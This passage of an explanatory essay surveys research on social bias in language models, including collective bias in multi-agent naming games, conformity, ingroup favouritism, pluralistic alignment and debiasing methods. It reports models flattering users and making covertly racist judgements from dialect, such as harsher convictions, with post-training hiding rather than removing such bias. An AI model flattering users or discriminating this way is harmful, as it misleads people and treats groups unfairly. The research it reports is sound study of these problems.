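A bias can also form through interactions between models. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen copies each picked a name from a list of letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five interactions, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

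The groups nevertheless agreed on a single name, in most cases within 15 rounds. They settled on some letters much more often than others, though each should win equally often if the letters were interchangeable. This happened even when a single agent showed no preference. Choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 picked M on its first move 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, but groups of Llama 3.1 agents still favoured M.

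The researchers traced the difference to the third interaction. In the second, agents almost always kept a name that had worked and switched from one that had failed, whichever letter it was. In the third, they chose M 56.3% of the time. Agents that had failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had failed first with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. As more agents chose M, others were more likely to succeed with it, and its small advantage grew.

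Llama 3.1 already responded differently to the two letters after certain histories, so the group did not create the preference from nothing. A test of the model's first move could not detect this difference. The preference is collective in that it becomes visible only when agents interact, but it may still come from training.

The bias is also not unfair. Settling on M rather than Q denies nobody anything, just as driving on the left is not unfair to people who would have preferred the right. Fairness becomes a concern when a convention affects who gets what. For example, AI agents at several banks might exchange loan files and gradually settle on a rule about which applicants must supply extra documents. If the rule burdened one neighbourhood for no good reason, it would be unfair even if no agent had favoured that rule on its own.

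### Larger groups and words about people

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues replaced the letters with pairs of words such as "White" and "African". To simulate up to about 10,000 agents, they recorded a model's probability of choosing each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories, then used those probabilities to draw the agents' choices.

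A single GPT-4o agent had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and 100% at the largest. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Four models had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his" when tested alone, but in groups two converged on "her" and two on "his".

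These results show that testing one agent can fail to predict even the direction of a group's preference. However, the preferences don't follow familiar prejudices, and the agents were still only trying to say the same word.

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether such agreement reflects reasoning, bias or chance. It finds that larger groups suppress random drift, which fits Flint and colleagues' results. An early coincidence can decide the outcome in a small group, while a large group reaches the same outcome every time. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) counts a shared regularity as a norm only if similar groups can settle on different ones. By that standard, the largest groups have no norm of their own, because the model's responses have already determined the result.

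Real systems may combine different models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) tested mixed groups from seven model families and reports that the stronger model's convention takes over. One company's model could therefore spread its preferences to agents that other companies built.

#### Opinions held in place by conformity

The agents in the naming game had a reason to match each other. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed it. They showed each agent everyone else's opinions and asked which of two it supported, with no reward for agreeing. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of the choices fitted one formula:

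P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

P is the probability of choosing opinion A, and m is the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B. β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. If 90% of the group supports B, m is −0.8 and the probability of choosing A falls to 6%. This is less than the 10% who support A, so the group moves further towards B, even though its members individually lean towards A.

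This happened with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. When 50 agents started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they ended up supporting self-identification. When about 90% started out supporting biological sex classification, almost every group kept that position. Adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion could also shift a group, and the group did not shift back after those agents were removed. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the group always returned to renewable energy.

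The paper calls such outcomes "misaligned" because the group holds the opinion its members lean against, whether or not that opinion is unfair or wrong.

### Favouring one's own group

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) provides the most up-to-date evidence, covering 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, spent ten rounds sharing out points. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Favouritism is the difference between the two amounts.

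Earlier studies had found that a group label alone produces strong favouritism. Chen found the same when agents gave up nothing by sharing, but the effect fell to about two points when they could keep points for themselves. In that case, what agents had seen others do in the game had a larger effect, adding about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It also affected how agents treated strangers with the same labels, so they had generalised from individuals to a group.

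To test the cause, Chen replaced the real history with invented ones in which each group favoured itself, everyone shared equally, or the agent's own group favoured the other group.

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone shares equally | Own group favours the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
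| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

Most models copied whatever they had observed. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes an "intrinsic" bias in AI agents towards their perceived ingroup, even when humans are involved. Chen found no sign of such a fixed disposition.

The newest models did not develop favouritism on their own. In real play, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so its agents had no favouritism to copy. When it was given a history of favouritism, it copied it. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly did not, although it did copy generosity towards the other group. An even-handed model may therefore become biased if it joins a group that is already biased.

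The stronger models also gave more weight to how a person had treated them than to the person's group when the two conflicted. This resembles Wu and colleagues' finding that relevant personal details reduce stereotyping. The hiring game provides few such details, and nobody knows whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do better at it than o3 did.

### A learned bias and a learned tendency

Arguably, none of these biases is really new, because models learned to generalise quickly during training. Pretraining rewards this. If a novel calls a character stingy on the first page, the character will probably behave that way later, so a model that generalises from one remark will predict the rest of the book better. Tech Brew quotes a co-author of the hiring study as saying that generalising from limited data is "literally a lot of what they're optimized for".

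The argument is probably right about the tendency, but a tendency to form biases is not itself a bias. A model that links men with science has learned an association from its text, and the direction of that association is predictable. A model that becomes biased against Aimas after one Aima doctor fails has learned a way of responding to evidence, and which group suffers depends on what happens after its release. Removing every stereotype from the training text could weaken the link between men and science without changing how the model responds to new evidence.

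Yechiam and Tarabeih provide evidence that models generalise too readily from reports about people. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about an experiment in which participants had either avoided losses or sought gains, then offered the models the same bets. The models shifted towards the participants' choices, and the size of the experiment, 43 participants or 10,583, made almost no difference.

In another test, two currencies had equal value, and people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger amount, so this choice is not evidence of a preference for either currency. The models favoured Tenits anyway, about as strongly as when people had accepted a smaller amount to get them. The prompt also mentioned that people treat the two currencies differently, which may have encouraged the mistake.

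A model may copy a behaviour even after being warned that it is a bias. After reading the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains, compared with 1.09 times without any paper. However, its instructions were to use only the information provided, which strongly encouraged it to copy the result.

These experiments concern money rather than social groups, but they suggest another explanation for the hiring game. Psychologists had published studies of people forming stereotypes in such games, and a model trained on those papers might imitate the participants. Imitation alone would not easily explain why most models stereotyped much more than people did, or why the roles of the groups changed from game to game.

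It is also unclear which stage of training produces the tendency. Flint Ashery and colleagues found collective bias even in models without fine-tuning, so post-training is not necessary for that effect. The hiring study compared only finished models, so it can't show which stage is responsible.

Removing the tendency altogether would also make a model worse at learning new tasks. Wu and colleagues point out that a model uses the same ability to generalise from a few examples when it picks up a task from a short demonstration. A model that ignored its first few observations would be slower to stereotype Aimas, but it would also take longer to learn how a user wants a table laid out.

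## When a model repeats what society believes, is that knowledge or bias?

In the hiring game, the models were wrong about Aimas, because every candidate had the same chance of success. Real groups do differ in some ways, so a common belief that a model repeats about one of them may be true. Whether repeating it is bias depends on the kind of belief and on what people use the model for.

### Four sources of one association

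Suppose a model has learned to expect "she" in sentences about nurses. Four kinds of text could have taught it this.

| What the text contains | Example | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A true statistic | Most nurses are women | Count the nurses |
| A false stereotype | Men are too clumsy to be nurses | Compare how well men and women do the job |
| A moral norm | Nursing is no job for a man | No count can settle it |
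| A record of past injustice | Staff lists from a hospital that refused to hire men | Find out how the hospital chose its staff |

All four put "nurse" near "she", so the association alone can't show which was responsible. Even text that attacks a stereotype can contribute to the association. A commenter on Narayanan's post *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines trained on language corpora* pointed out that a rant against linking men with programming would probably strengthen that link in word vectors. How often people mention something also doesn't necessarily reflect how common it is. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) notes that people mention heads more often than kidneys, even though kidneys aren't rarer.

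Earlier sections described examples of the first two kinds. Word vectors tracked the actual share of women in different jobs, while online pictures wrongly made working women look younger than working men. An example of a norm is the old American consensus that women should not have careers, which most Americans now reject.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, cites a clearly documented injustice at St George's Hospital Medical School, which used a program to screen applicants. Its design followed a careful analysis of how staff had been screening them. The program accurately modeled the staff's decisions, but a 1988 report found that it unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names.

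Knowledge and bias can overlap. If employers turned women away from a profession for decades, the small number of women in it today is both a true statistic and a result of that injustice.

### Is prejudice part of what words mean?

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the word-association paper, makes a bold case for treating learned prejudice as knowledge. They argue, roughly, that a system learns what a word means from how people use it. In machine learning, "bias" is any prior information that a system brings to a new case, and they hold that no system can act intelligently without some. Associating flowers with pleasantness is a bias in this sense, and so is associating white-sounding names with pleasantness. On their account, we can tell the two apart only because we know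 that the second one harms people, so an algorithm without that knowledge can't remove the prejudice and leave the rest.

They put this as "bias is meaning", and warned that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". For example, associations between gender and occupation would do harm in a program that rates job applicants, but a researcher would need them to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work. Opinions about what counts as prejudice also change over time and differ between cultures. The vectors reproduced the greater stigma attached to mental illness than to physical illness, and they asked who should decide whether to correct it.

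The claim about meaning drew quick objections. The computer scientist Hal Daumé III commented on Narayanan's post that being male is not part of what "doctor" means, even if the two go together in text. If "meaning" covers every pattern in how people use a word, then "bias is meaning" is true only by definition. Bryson replied that it may be "going too far to say that all bias is meaning". Schmidt (2016) added in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* that word vectors are only a compressed table of word counts and can't prove anything about meaning by themselves.

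Caliskan and colleagues dropped the slogan from the version they published in 2017. There they call harmful associations "stereotyped" and keep the word "prejudiced" for actions based on them. In an update to a blog post, Bryson (2016) called the published article much more accurate and said the authors were "slightly mortified" by parts of the draft.

The objections don't refute the weaker claim that removing an association from a general-purpose model can take away something somebody needs. But that doesn't justify leaving the association in place everywhere. Schmidt worried that the draft excused engineers from responsibility, since nobody needs a professional ethicist to know that a job-recommendation program should be corrected. The two sides may not disagree much, because the draft can also be read as saying that developers should correct vectors when they use them, not before they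 distribute them.

This fits the 1996 definition, under which bias must be both systematic and unfair. The link between white-sounding names and pleasant words is systematic, but nobody loses anything while it is only a table of numbers on a researcher's computer. A company might, however, score film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out that a review would then score higher if it mentioned an actor with a European American name than if it mentioned one with an African American name. If the company promotes films by these scores, Black actors lose work for a bad reason, and the association is then unfair as well as systematic, which makes it bias under the definition.

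In *We didn't prove prejudice is true*, Bryson (2017) also suggests that stereotypes may simply be real regularities that society has decided to change. This describes the occupations well, but a culture can also preserve associations that have no fact behind them. Bryson's own counterexample is the left hand, which people still associate with badness, although hardly anyone in Europe has believed for centuries that the left side of the body is bad.

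### Bias without a stored belief

Johnson shows that a biased system may not follow any biased rule. So even if a model's associations can be harmless until someone acts on them, we may not find the bias by looking at the rules a system follows when it acts.

The example is a program that predicts whether a person is good or bad with computers. It stores the ages of people whose abilities are already known, finds the five closest in age to a new person, and goes with the majority. Suppose the new person is 70, and the five closest are these:

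| Age | Known ability |
| --- | --- |
| 66 | Bad |
| 68 | Bad |
| 71 | Good |
| 73 | Bad |
| 75 | Bad |

The vote is four to one, so the program answers "bad". Its code only subtracts ages and counts votes, and the same method could separate skis from snowboards by length and width. No line of the code says that old people are bad with computers, but the program behaves as if it held that stereotype. Johnson calls such biases "truly implicit" and suggests that people can have them too. A woman might sincerely believe that older colleagues are as good with computers as anyone else, yet always assume that her elderly colleague Jan needs help joining a video call.

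The age pattern could have several causes. The developer might have collected the data in a library on a day when teenagers were teaching care home residents to use social media. Whoever labelled the data might have underrated older people. Or older people might be worse with computers on average, perhaps because of how society has treated them. Better data collection would fix the first two problems but not the third.

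Deleting age from the data might not help either. The program could get much the same result from people's trust in Fox News, whose viewers had a median age of 65 in 2016. A harmless-looking trait can stand in for a sensitive one, which Johnson calls the Proxy Problem.

Johnson uses "bias" neutrally, for any assumption a learner needs to go beyond its evidence. A robot that assumes light comes from above is biased in this sense, even though the assumption is usually right. This definition helps explain how bias arises, but it doesn't settle which biases are wrong. Under the 1996 definition, the computer-skills program, which is systematic, is biased only if it is also unfair. Few people would object if a library used its predictions to offer free lessons. If an employer used the same predictions to reject applicants, a skilled 70-year-old would be turned down because of other people's abilities.

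Stinson objects that Johnson considers only biased data and so misses bias in the algorithm itself. The objection matters for amplification because both a program's data and its rule for choosing answers can amplify bias.

### Models as cultural technologies

It may be misleading to say that a model "believes" anything. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that we should think of large models primarily as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents. A later paper, Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), compares them with libraries and languages, and also with markets and bureaucracies.

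Shalizi (2025) explains that a technology is cultural when it changes how ideas pass from one mind to another through an outside form, such as speech, a drawing or a demonstration. Writing, printing and sound recording did this, and language models do it too. Shalizi considers these models less like minds than like "a new form of information retrieval".

On this view, asking whether a model is prejudiced makes as little sense as asking whether a library is. A library can own racist books without treating any reader unfairly, and historians need it to keep them. But it can also discriminate in other ways, such as shelving one group's books in a basement that few visitors find. The comparison is a reason to examine the filters, votes and ratings that determine which writing a model passes on and how prominently. A model that screens job applicants is more like a bureaucracy, which can discriminate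 systematically even if no official in it dislikes anyone.

The comparison also has a weakness, because a chatbot's users can't easily tell whether an answer is a statistic or an old prejudice. Library books have authors and dates, so readers can see that a 1913 encyclopedia is old. A chatbot blends its sources and usually presents the result in the same confident tone.

The idea that models retrieve information humans have accumulated explains novel bias less well. No one had accumulated any information about Tufas and Aimas, so the models in the hiring game could not have retrieved their stereotypes from people. Retrieval will explain less of what models do as companies use them to make long series of decisions.

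### When an accurate average is an unfair reason

The hardest cases are those where the belief about a group is correct. An article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, discusses a voter who wants a highly assertive president. Even if women are less assertive on average, many women are highly assertive and many men are not.

Suppose, using invented figures, that assertiveness scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 and average 52 for men and 48 for women.

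| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 52 | 48 |
| Share scoring above 60 | 21% | 12% |
| Share of all people above 60, if the groups are equally large | 65% | 35% |

A randomly chosen woman is more assertive than a randomly chosen man 39% of the time. A voter who used the average difference between men and women to rule out women would reject more than a third of the people who meet the voter's standard. The statistic is true, but it is a poor reason to reject a particular candidate, because the voter can observe her assertiveness directly.

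Sometimes the best evidence a model has is what is true of most people in a group. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and in 2016 Google Translate translated sentences using it as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse", as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reported. Since most nurses are women, always writing "she" is the most accurate guess, but it is wrong for every male nurse. The errors are systematic in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense, because they all fall on one group. In a translated sentence the harm is usually small, and the program could avoid it by offering both versions. In lending or hiring, the same strategy would turn away every member of the minority, however well suited.

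Using individual information doesn't end the argument, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. US courts use this software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the software's predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, as Simon and colleagues recount. An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows how both sides could be right.

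| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 500 | 800 |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Of these, wrongly labelled high risk | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

In both groups, people labeled "high risk" have a 60% chance of reoffending. Yet someone in Group A who will not reoffend is three times as likely to get that label as someone in Group B who will not. This happens because the overall reoffending rate is 40% in Group A and 28% in Group B. Johnson cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that no imperfect predictor can avoid such conflicts when the rates differ. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters more, on grounds other than accuracy.

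The rates may also reflect injustice, as in the policing feedback loop that Dobbe and colleagues described. A prediction of future arrests can then be accurate and still be unfair.

Johnson's example from philosophy departments is less dramatic but harder to resolve. Women hold about 25% of the posts but write about 14% to 16% of the papers in philosophy journals. A hiring committee that counts publications will disadvantage women, but ignoring publications means losing a reasonable measure of research ability. The committee might consider it less accurate to ignore publications, but its standard of accuracy comes from a profession that favoured men.

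Fairness depends on accuracy, but also on whether better information about the person is available, who suffers from the errors, and whether past discrimination produced the pattern.

### Delphi and moral judgements from a crowd

Moral norms raise a different problem because there is no census to compare them with. The best-known attempt to learn them from ordinary people is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in October 2021. Users described an action, and Delphi returned a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay".

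Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described the system in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They trained it on about 1.7 million moral judgements from several existing datasets. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including the forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and readers say who was in the wrong. Others came from the advice column Dear Abby. Paid crowdworkers supplied most of the judgements.

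Delphi therefore learned from a mixture of collective and curated data. Forum users influenced which problems it learned about, and crowdworkers influenced the answers. A forum of mostly young English speakers will supply many quarrels about flatmates and few about dowries, so Delphi's training would have gaps even if the crowdworkers judged every problem fairly.

The system gave sensible answers to many everyday questions, but users soon found alarming ones. It rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a Black woman, and it rated genocide as acceptable if it would make everybody happy. Hardly any of the crowdworkers can have believed that about genocide, so the answer looks like a failure to generalise, in which the words about happiness affected the rating more than the word "genocide" did. The answer about race and gender may have a similar cause, or it may reflect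 the association between white-sounding names and pleasant words. In either case, a model's moral judgements are weak evidence of what the crowdworkers believe.

Even if a model copied the crowd's views perfectly, the way it states them could be a problem. The researchers presented Delphi as a description of how people judge, but "it's wrong" sounds like an instruction. Suppose 55% of crowdworkers call an action wrong and 45% call it fine. A system that answers "it's wrong" takes the majority's side and hides the disagreement. The answer "55% of the people we asked think it's wrong" shows the disagreement and, if the figure is accurate, is knowledge about that group.

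### Represent people's values or correct them?

One response to such disagreement is pluralistic alignment. Alignment means making an AI system act in line with human intentions or values, and pluralists want the system to reflect the variety of those values instead of a single average. Researchers distinguish three versions. Take the question of whether parents should ever smack a child. According to UNICEF, about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly.

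- An "Overton" model would set out the range of views that people consider reasonable.
- A "distributional" model would match the population, so about 30% of its answers would defend physical punishment.
- A "steerable" model would adopt the outlook of whichever community the user asked for.

There is a good case for some pluralism in the values models learn. Models' default answers resemble those of a fairly small part of the world, and ordinary post-training averages away disagreement between raters as if it were noise. A company that claims to teach "human values" this way has chosen some people's values over others' without saying so. Averaging also removes minority views, which are sometimes right. For example, the now common view that women may have careers was once unpopular.

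Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, accept the criticism of averaging but reject pluralism as the main goal. They argue that many of the values AI leaves out are harmful. Surveys find majorities against accepting gay people in much of the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Eurasia, and hundreds of millions of people accept wife-beating in some circumstances. Kazeev and Phan argue that a system that faithfully represented every group's views on gender or outsiders would still be biased, because it would offer a range of biased views to choose from.

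They want every model to meet a minimum standard, or "floor". Under this standard, the model must aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. For example, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. Above the floor, it should adapt to local customs and to real differences in values, such as how much adult children owe their parents.

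The proposal is strongest where people's reactions conflict with their stated wishes. Users say they want accurate and honest answers, but they also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. In such cases, a developer can correct a model using the users' own standards.

Kazeev and Phan also cite some less convincing evidence, including a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Someone can agree with that statement and still hate that it's true. The figure measures what people think happens, so a model that repeated it would be passing on that belief, not approval of bribery.

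A bigger difficulty is that some objectionable views are consistent with the ideals of the people who hold them. A person who supports caste segregation may sincerely aspire to a society with more of it, and the floor doesn't clearly exclude that view either. Kazeev and Phan say that accuracy and competence can be checked against reality, while values such as gender roles have no such outside test. They also allow a model to adapt to local values when no outside test favours one side and both sides respect the floor. Under that rule, a model might be allowed to adapt to some sexist norms.

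Requiring lawfulness doesn't rule out discrimination, because laws can be unjust. Sex between people of the same sex is a crime in 67 countries, and parents may legally hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. Kazeev and Phan reply that they mean predictable and equal application of rules, not obedience to every statute. This definition avoids endorsing bad laws, but an unjust rule can also be applied predictably. To rule out discrimination, the floor would need an explicit principle of equal treatment, which is a moral commitment that a benchmark can't measure.

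Pluralists also accept limits. The framework by Sorensen and colleagues, which introduced the three versions above, lets developers exclude unsafe and unreasonable answers. So the two camps disagree less about whether to have limits than about how prominent they should be and who should set them.

### Who decides which values are flaws?

Kazeev and Phan propose publishing the floor with the reasons for it, revising it in numbered versions, and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They don't think this requires a new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already set such standards in practice. That description is realistic, but most users have no vote in this process. People in Jordan or Nigeria, for example, have little influence over which tests a company in California decides its models must pass.

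Following users' preferences instead is not very democratic either. Kazeev and Phan point out that in practice it means following whichever raters the developer could afford to pay. They add that a fair procedure can still produce unfair norms, since majorities have often voted to exclude minorities. Both points are right, and they suggest that neither expert standards nor majority preference should be decisive.

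Much of the dispute is easier to settle if we separate describing values from acting on them. When a student asks what people in a country think about homosexuality, the model should report the majority view accurately, even if it is hostile, because softening it would misinform the student. When an employer uses a model to rank applicants, the model should not apply a prejudice just because it is popular. Elected legislatures and courts in many countries already reject that justification through discrimination law.

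Personal advice falls between the two. If a woman asks whether to take a job that her family opposes, statistics can't settle the question, and the law usually doesn't either. A model can explain what people in her community and elsewhere think, and prompt her to say what she wants. But its answer still has to put some considerations first, and at present the company that trained it largely decides which.

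## What reduces such bias, and at what cost?

After a company decides which of a model's attitudes are unfair, it still has to remove them. It can change the training text, the post-training, whose preferences count, or how the finished model is used. Governments can require some of these changes by law.

### Filtering and rebalancing the data

The most direct remedy is to change the text before a model learns from it. But a filter covering billions of web pages will always miss some biased text, and the experiment with partisan posts showed that removing only half of the biased sentences does little.

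Filters also remove text unintentionally. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that filters designed to catch harmful text generally removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. A careless filter, such as the C4 blocklist, can also remove much of the little minority speech that training sets contain. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training sets.

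Models can imitate the dialect, but not accurately. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared interviews and tweets that three models wrote in the dialect with 272 real interviews and a large sample of tweets. One model, Llama 3, used the habitual "be" (as in "He be doing too much", meaning that he always does) only 14% as often as people did. "Ain't" appeared in about 85 of every 10,000 sentences in the real interviews, compared with about 254, 159 and fewer than one in the three models' interviews.

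The invented interviews often described absent fathers, gangs and escape through basketball or the army, though some also expressed pride in Black history. The prompts told the models to speak as an African American from a particular city, so the stereotypes may be a response to race rather than dialect. Dunlap and McCoy call for more diverse training data but did not test whether it would help.

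Rebalancing adds text instead of removing it. A common technique is counterfactual data augmentation, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes as replacing words that identify a group, such as gendered pronouns, to create a balanced dataset. If 90 of 100 sentences about nurses use "she" and 10 use "he", adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped produces 100 of each. The new set gives a model no basis for predicting one pronoun over the other.

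Swapping gendered words in the training text also keeps the model from learning a true statistic, that most nurses are women. Automatic swapping can produce nonsense, such as a man who gives birth. The method works best for biases that depend on a pair of words; to balance two dialects, a developer would have to rewrite whole sentences.

Removing all harmful text from the training data may not be the best policy. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the model more toxic at first, but made the toxicity easier to remove later. The model had formed a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, so the researchers could suppress it with less damage to other abilities. The model was small and the tests measured toxic language rather than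 stereotypes, but the result suggests that heavy filtering can make post-training less effective.

### Does post-training remove bias or hide it?

Post-training costs far less than training a new model, and developers have increasingly relied on it instead of filtering. In the small models described earlier, post-training left stereotypes largely in place. Tests on larger models suggest that it mainly changes a model's answers to questions that are obviously about race or gender.

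#### Dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. The researchers gave models a tweet in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", or the same tweet in Standard American English. They then measured how likely the model was to describe the writer with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. They tested 12 versions of five models, using 2,019 translated pairs and unrelated tweets in each dialect.

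In GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". In surveys from 1933 and 1951, Americans also put these three among their top five adjectives for African Americans. When the researchers asked models about African Americans directly, the adjectives were much more positive.

The researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5 to see what the feedback had changed. The figures show how favourable the top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

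| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shows text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback widens the gap between open and hidden stereotypes. The gap did widen, because the open answers improved by a statistically significant amount. The hidden answers showed no statistically significant change. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models.

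The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For a defendant who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in Standard American English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures are little evidence of the size of any real effect. But a company that screened applicants' social media posts with such a model could easily reject people because of their grammar, which would be bias in the full sense.

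Hofmann and colleagues checked whether a general bias against non-standard writing could explain the results. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that it was not an adequate explanation. They argue that developers train models to avoid open racism because they know about it, but the usual feedback datasets contain no examples that teach equal treatment of the two dialects.

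*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to give a tweet in African American English the same score as its standard English version reduces dialect bias. Developers would need paired texts like these for every dialect they want to protect. The paper also reports that the bias grew when a model compared two texts directly instead of judging them one at a time, which is a problem for employers who use models to rank applicants.

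GPT-4 was the newest model Hofmann and colleagues tested, and the evidence on later models is thinner. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) used only 15 sentence pairs. It found that Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2 tended to infer limited schooling and a working-class background from African American English, but that the models rated nearly all speakers of both dialects as unlikely to get into trouble.

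*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six models continue a text in the dialect it began in. All six assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation, even after text in African American English. The results were less uniform when the models had to choose between two continuations, and Gemma-3 chose the dialect 63.4% of the time. These results don't show whether the prejudice Hofmann and colleagues found is still as strong, because preferring standard English is different from associating people who speak otherwise with laziness.

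#### Word associations

GPT-4 passed the standard tests of open bias almost perfectly. On questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, then gave it and seven other models a task modelled on the Implicit Association Test. The model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group words, such as "girl" or "boy", next to each. The score is

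bias = (share of "girl" choices that went to arts words) + (share of "boy" choices that went to science words) − 1

A score of 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype, 0 means no pattern and −1 means the reverse. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "girl" next to seven school subjects, five of them arts or humanities, and "boy" next to seven others, five of them sciences. That answer scored 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another answer, which scored 1, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

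Across the eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared, and larger models tended to show stronger bias. The models also made stereotyped decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then tended to suggest that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben lead one on management. A one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would turn a 50% chance into 73%. GPT-4 was less biased when asked about one person at a time.

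Bai and colleagues chose these low-stakes decisions so that neither answer would look blameworthy. As a result, the models rarely refused, but some of their answers would harm nobody. The tests date from early 2024.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, tested Llama 3 before and after post-training.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees openly with a racist association | 49.6% | 8.1% |
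| Links "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score about 50% on the second test, so post-training seemed to make the hidden bias worse. But when the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model's score fell to 38.5%. Its internal states represented "black" and "white" mainly as colours. Sun and colleagues think its safeguards failed to activate because the model had not represented the question as one that might be about race.

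The test may instead partly measure what English speakers associate with the colour black, as in "black mood", rather than an attitude to people. The researchers also inserted the internal state from an unambiguous phrase about race into a smaller Llama model, and its score fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, which fits both explanations. Either way, developers can't rely on a safeguard that works only when a sensitive subject is easy to recognise.

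#### Newer models and step-by-step reasoning

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same association test on 15 stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
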